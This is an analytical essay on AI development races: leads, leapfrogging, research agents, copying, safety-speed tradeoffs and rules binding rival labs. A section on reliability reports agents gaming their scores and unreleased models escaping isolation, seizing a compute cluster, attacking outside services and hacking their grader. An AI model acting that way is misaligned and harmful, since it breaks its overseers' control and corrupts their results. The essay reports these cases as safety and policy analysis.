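A follower can leapfrog the leader by getting lucky in an early stage of research. Suppose a company has to find a workable concept before it can develop a product. The leader has spent longer looking for the concept, but the follower may find it first. The follower is then ahead, and the former leader may quit. This possibility may keep a follower searching for some time, depending on the costs and the chances of success.

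Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible. In another version of the race, each company can take one step per period at a low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost. It sees its rival's progress only when the period ends. If the companies are level and close to the finish, both take two steps. A company that is two or more steps behind quits. A company that is one step behind sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one.

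Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and a sprint of two steps costs 20. The leader has two steps left and the follower three. In equilibrium, the leader sprints a third of the time, just often enough to make the follower's expected profit from sprinting zero. The follower quits about 94% of the time and otherwise sprints. So even when leapfrogging is possible, a one-step lead usually ends this race.

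The result is easier to apply when the lead is measured in time. A company's progress stays hidden for one period, which is how long the leader takes to cover one step at its cheaper pace. The follower therefore competes only if the leader is ahead by no more than this delay. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead becomes enough to drive the follower out.

Later papers examined how hard companies work during a race. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about research results and found that the leader worked harder than the follower, and that both worked harder as the gap narrowed. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. A lead can thus grow simply because the follower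 has less reason to invest, although the leader may relax once it is far ahead.

### Does AI resemble a patent race?

AI developers satisfy these conditions only in part. A patent race has one prize, while several AI companies can sell models at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, each company earns profits throughout the race, and its profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rivals' technology improves. A company in second place may still earn enough to continue. A single-prize race would fit AI better if almost all customers moved to the best model, or if the cost of developing the next model grew beyond what two companies could recover.

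The leading American companies also leapfrog each other often, which gives investors a reason to keep funding whichever company is temporarily behind.

AI developers' progress is also partly hidden from their rivals. The model of AI competition in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. In practice, that lag can be as long as many of the measured leads between developers. By the logic of the patent race, a follower might reasonably keep competing because it could pull ahead before the leader noticed.

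Publishing internal progress would shorten that delay and help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving, but it could also make a small lead more discouraging to followers. It is unclear how strong this effect would be, because AI companies can learn from published progress as well as react to it.

Followers can also take bigger risks. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models contests in which competitors can gamble. A follower that is not far behind stays in the race because a risky move might let it catch up. An AI developer might use most of its experiment compute on one unproven training method. If risky moves offer no chance of an unusually large gain, the model returns to the result in which a tiny lead ends the race.

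Quitting may also be easier to reverse in AI. In the 1983 race, a company that pauses can only fall further behind, because its rival shares nothing. An AI developer that stops training leading models can wait for others to publish methods or release open-weight models, then return at a lower cost. It would still need enough chips and skilled staff, which may be hard to replace once it has given them up.

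The research feedback loop could make followers more likely to quit, because a lead of the same number of months would span more generations of models. Whether investors still saw a chance for a follower to leapfrog the leader would depend on how much the follower could copy and how many generations the leader could keep hidden.

### Kokotajlo's case for gradual progress

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world even if AI progress was gradual, like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

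His argument started from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

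Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep such a lead, because research would speed up more than leaks and spying would. An AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years, whereas Britain, which failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, had to guard a whole economy for decades. Investors could support the company in the meantime, as Google's parent company was then supporting DeepMind despite DeepMind's heavy losses. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

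The strongest reply came from Kokotajlo himself, who later realised that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time. A lead in time shrinks when everyone's research speeds up. He compared this to two cars accelerating on a ramp with a strong wind behind them. If the wind provides 90% of their acceleration, the distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

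A project that produces only a tenth of the progress it uses therefore can't count on a three-year lead lasting through rapid growth. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping such a lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years could be decisive if it lasted, and that a single company might hold such a lead if it did about 30% of the relevant research.

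However, a lead lasts longer when the leader's own agents produce most of the advances it uses. Leading developers now publish less of their research than they used to and use their own agents for a growing share of it. The correction therefore weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than it would if most research were open.

A critic also objected that a project that refuses to sell its technology gives up income it needs for chips and other people's inventions, so competitors that do sell can outgrow it. Kokotajlo answered that investors could cover the costs for a few years. This was easier to believe in 2019, when he put DeepMind's losses at about a billion dollars a year. Anthropic now spends almost ten times that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, so few investors could afford to support a comparable company with no sales.

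A company can partly avoid this problem by selling the use of its models while keeping its methods and best research agents private. A government could also fund a secret project with taxes. The critic agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead of other countries to win a war. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore more convincing for a state or a state-backed company than for a company that has to earn the money for its next generation of chips.

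## Does a developer that settles for good-enough research agents fall behind for good?

Even where a lead can last, a developer that settles for good-enough research agents falls behind only if settling slows its research. How much the research slows depends on what the developer settles for.

### Four ways to settle

A developer can settle for good-enough research agents in several ways. It can freeze its agents at a fixed ability, for example once they can do a week's work unaided. It can raise its standard with each generation to keep its agents close to the best. It can keep improving its agents but limit which problems they may choose or what they may do without permission. Or it can spend less on agents and more on something else. All four count as satisficing in Simon's sense, because the developer accepts agents that meet a standard instead of looking for the best it could build.

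Under this argument, the frozen developer loses the most ground. A developer with a rising standard also loses ground, but how much depends on how often it upgrades. Suppose two developers start at level 1, and the leader's pace always equals its current level, as in the earlier exponential example. The other developer's pace equals the level it had reached at its last upgrade.

| The other developer upgrades its agents | Its level after three years (leader: 20) | Time it loses to the leader |
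|---|---|---|
| Every month | 18 | 2 weeks a year |
| Every six months | 11 | 2.3 months a year |
| Every year | 8 | 3.7 months a year |
| Never | 4 | 3.7 months in the first year, 8.5 months in the third |

The last column compares the dates on which the two developers reach the same level. Upgrades compound like interest in a savings account, which earns less when it is added once a year than when it is added every month. A developer that upgrades often loses little by settling for slightly outdated agents, but one that upgrades once a year falls steadily further behind unless it also copies from the leader.

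### Frozen agents

After three years, the leader is at 20 and the frozen developer is at 4. Since the frozen developer still advances by only 1 a year, it would need another 16 years to reach the leader's current level. The leader's lead in time was less than nine months after the first year and more than four years after the second. Premise 5 describes this case well.

But the developer can end the freeze. If, after three years, it builds agents that match its own level, its pace jumps from 1 to 4 and it starts retracing the leader's path. The time lead drops from 16 years to 19 months and stays there. If it ends the freeze after one year, it trails by less than four months. Under exponential growth, then, a temporary freeze delays the developer by a fixed amount of time.

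Waiting is more dangerous when growth is faster than exponential. Under the squared rule, the leader reaches level 10 after about 11 months, while the frozen developer is at 1.9. If the frozen developer reacts only then, the leader reaches level 100 in another 33 days, and it gets there five months after the leader. The leader could use those five months to make its advantage permanent.

These examples assume that a developer can build better agents as soon as it decides to. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, an essay on planning research, gives a reason to doubt this. It compares possible advances to gates that open only under pressure, so a team learns which ones are ready by pushing on them. A developer that has stopped pushing would have to relearn which gates are ready, though it could see from the leader's products which had already opened.

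A frozen developer can also copy the leader. Suppose copying raises its level at a yearly rate of half the gap between them, on top of its own research. After three years it is at 8.4 instead of 4, and in the long run it approaches a third of the leader's level.

To see why, let the leader grow at rate g and let the follower copy at rate d. When the follower's level is a share q of the leader's, copying adds d × (1 − q) times the leader's level each year. To keep its share steady, the follower has to add g × q times that level. The follower's own research becomes negligible as both levels rise, so the two amounts balance when

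q = d ÷ (d + g)

With d = 0.5 and g = 1, the follower's level is one third of the leader's. The leader takes 1.1 years to triple its level, so the follower stays 1.1 years behind. The follower can no longer take the lead by its own efforts, but it stays in the competition.

If the leader grows faster than exponentially, its growth rate g keeps rising, and a follower that copies at a fixed rate falls towards zero as a share of the leader's level. Under the squared rule, with copying at 0.5 a year, the follower is at 2.4 when the leader reaches 10, at 3.5 when the leader reaches 100 and at 4.6 when the leader reaches 1,000. A higher fixed rate only delays this decline. To hold a third of the leader's level, the follower would always have to copy at half the leader's growth rate, so copying would have to speed up as fast as research does.

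If the leader eventually stops at level 100, the same follower reaches level 50 in about 15 months and level 100 in about eight years, but it is a much weaker competitor during those years.

### Agents with limits, and less money for agents

An agent with bounded goals can still be a strong researcher. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, the agents far outperformed the human researchers even though people had set the problem and the scoring rules. As long as agents are worse than skilled people at judging goals, a developer loses little by letting people choose them, and may even benefit. It will lose more if agents become better at choosing problems than the people who oversee them.

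Limits on autonomy slow research when agents have to wait for permission. If agents take ten days to do a piece of research and people take one day to review it, review adds 10% to the total time. Once agents can do the same work in a day, review doubles the total time. Agents can work on other problems while they wait, so total output suffers mainly when the next experiment depends on the last result or when reviewers cannot keep up. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if automating first brings a decisive advantage.

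Anthropic adopted a limit of this kind at the end of November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

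If a new generation of agents takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and by less in practice because the previous generation can keep working. If research agents cut the cycle to one month, the same wait could lengthen it by almost half. A fixed wait therefore restricts a developer more as research speeds up, as a speed limit should.

Häggström considers the commitment hopelessly small. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then add up to 84 days, which is very little extra time for safety work. A commitment this small is also weak evidence that Anthropic could bear a larger sacrifice.

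The money a developer saves on agents still helps its research if it buys something else that research needs, as with the compute-rich developer whose weaker agents kept up with a rival's. Suppose agents do all the research work, and a developer divides a fixed stock of chips between running agents and running experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, the best split gives agents 55% of the chips. Giving them only 40% slows research by about 4%, and giving them 30% slows it by about 13%. Moderate cuts to the agents' share slow research only a little because the extra experiments make up for most of the loss.

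Cutting the whole research budget delays a developer more, but still less than in proportion to the cut. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three American companies, or labs, that complete the takeoff in 18 months when they put half of their computing power into capability research, as in Gan's earlier scenario. A lab that halves its research share needs 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months partly because Gan assumes that doubling research compute raises the pace by about 40%. Gan also assumes that every lab's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, so the slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips.

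In the same model, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds. The lab that halves its research share lowers its chance of winning from 33% to about 27% if its two rivals carry on as before. Gan set the value of a head start so that competing labs would choose to spend half of their computing power on research, and did not measure it.

### Do the most ambitious agents do the fastest research?

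So far, better agents have always meant faster research. That can fail if more ambitious agents make more mistakes or cheat more often.

Suppose one developer's agents finish a piece of research in five days, but one result in ten has a flaw that takes 40 days to find and undo. Each sound result then takes ten days on average. A rival's agents take eight days, but only one result in a hundred has such a flaw, so the rival gets a sound result about every 8.5 days, even with slower agents. The first developer would regain the advantage if it cut its share of flawed results below about 7%.

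Flaws delay a developer most when it discovers them late. Having to repeat a three-month training run because of a flaw uses up half of a six-month lead. When computing power for experiments is scarce, every test of a worthless idea also takes the place of a useful test.

Agents did cheat in 2026. If a developer had trusted the starting agent's scores in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment, it would have based its next experiments on many improvements that weren't real.

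A more serious incident happened at OpenAI in July. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but milder incidents.

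An agent that breaks into its grader produces scores that researchers cannot use, and nobody can run experiments on a cluster that agents have taken over. But it is unclear how much research time OpenAI lost, and Amodei discusses the incident as a safety problem. The case that unreliable agents slow research still rests more on reasoning than on measurements of lost time.

There is also evidence that stronger agents can be more reliable. The final agent in the same experiment scored higher than the starting agent and gamed its score less often. A developer that freezes its agents gives up that kind of improvement too. A rival that cares only about speed still has reason to avoid serious errors, so it will also pick reliable agents if they do faster research.

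Reliability therefore helps a developer that limits its agents or spends time checking them, but not one that stops improving them. It also gives companies no reason to prevent harm to other people, because such harm doesn't necessarily slow their own research.

### How long a cautious leader stays ahead

A developer that is ahead can slow down to be cautious and still stay ahead for a while. Suppose it leads by six months and then works at three quarters of its rival's pace. Its lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month, so the rival catches up after 24 months.

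time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (1 − the leader's relative pace)

A developer with a six-month lead stays ahead for five years if it works at 90% of its rival's pace, one year at half the pace, and six months if it stops. In each case, the rival catches up once the leader has accumulated six months of delay, whether all at once or over several years. These times are the same for exponential and faster growth, as long as the two developers follow the same path and neither copies the other.

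Three quarters is a realistic figure for 2026, since it is close to the earlier estimate for a developer whose agents were six months out of date. A permanent freeze sets a developer back more, because the rival's agents keep improving and the developer's relative pace keeps falling.

If the cautious developer stays at three quarters of its rival's pace after the rival passes it, it would fall another three months behind every year without copying. But it can now copy from the new leader. If progress is steady and copying closes 10% of the gap each month, as in Gan's earlier model, its lag would settle at two and a half months.

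Few developers have a six-month lead. Anthropic's public lead in November 2026 lasted about a week, though it may be further ahead internally. A developer working at three quarters of its rivals' pace would lose a one-week lead in four weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead.

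Caution may also help a developer recover some of what it gives up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices. He says other companies then took more interest in those practices because they wanted to hire the same people. If so, a cautious developer gains staff and also slows its rivals a little. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he does not say how large the effect is.

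### When teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety level s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

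A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

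s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this number is above 1, teams take full precautions. More teams or more enmity reduces safety, while a larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

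| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More information usually makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows its position knows when cutting precautions will help it. But with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

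When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a small lead therefore takes few precautions, but it takes more as its lead grows and can be completely safe if the lead is large enough. As in the 24-month example, the size of a developer's lead limits how cautious it can be.

The model supports the worry behind premise 5, but only by assuming much of it. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, so safer agents can never be better researchers. Each team chooses once, one team wins everything, and nobody can copy, catch up or react to a rival. The model has no research feedback loop, so it can't show whether a team that loses the first round could recover. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms all the companies equally. A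 company that bore more of the damage from its own carelessness would have more reason to be careful.

*To regulate or not* (2019) changes two of these assumptions. Its race takes many rounds, and the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety procedures. Following the procedures subtracts from a developer's payoff and limits its speed to 1, while developers that ignore them move faster.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

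Players made no fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that link was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A game between individuals is weak evidence about companies, but if companies react in the same way, a developer that falls behind through caution may not stay cautious for long.

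Companies that can observe each other may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that choose their speed at every moment. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold. If the danger is great enough, the leader can have a selfish reason to stop some distance past the threshold and wait until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower goes at full speed. When the danger is low, both companies race, and when it is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

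Secrecy makes such restraint harder in this model, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about information, because the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn. If a company can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, the rival has a reason not to start when it is being observed.

### Rules that bind every rival

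Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026, leaders of American AI companies were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow down, but that no company could slow down alone without falling too far behind. A rule binding all of them would remove most of that disadvantage.

For three competing labs, Gan starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. If all three follow the rule that would be best for them jointly, they cut research to 0.06% of computing power and need 69 months instead of 18, and the probability falls to 6%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls only to 57%.

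If only one of the three labs followed the rule, Gan's formulas imply that it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. If all three followed the rule, they would finish together and each would keep its one-in-three chance.

The contrast is stark partly because the rule is extreme and the assumed danger is very high. Labs in the model also cannot copy from each other unless they all publish, and income from customers does not affect their choices. At an assumed danger of 25%, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% when the assumed danger is 75%. Most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

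Gan finds that labs would also slow down if all of them published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

The effect of a common rule on existing leads depends on whether it limits developers' speed or their capability. If every developer moves at three quarters of its normal pace, a six-month lead becomes eight months and the order stays the same. Under a ceiling on capability, followers catch up with the leader once they reach the ceiling, so a company in front would lose much more from a ceiling than from a speed limit.

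The second of Amodei's two essays proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh reports that the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days instead of Anthropic's voluntary 14. If a new generation comes every six months, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by up to half. Every company under the law would have the same wait, so the wait wouldn't make any of them fall behind another.

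Existing commitments do much less. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

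A rule that applied only to American companies would shift the penalty from individual companies to the country as a whole. IFP warns that enforcement within the United States could put its companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, and recommends policies that don't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. If American developers slowed to three quarters of the Chinese pace, their average lead of seven months would last 28 months. It would last longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

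International rules need a way to check compliance. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a credible slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that rivals have accepted checks before, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

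None of these rules changes the equations for growing leads. If all developers agree to work at three quarters of their normal pace and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains three months on the others every year, and more if it also shortens its research cycle. Amodei wants every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, partly to check whether it keeps such commitments. Anthropic has begun to admit these evaluators.
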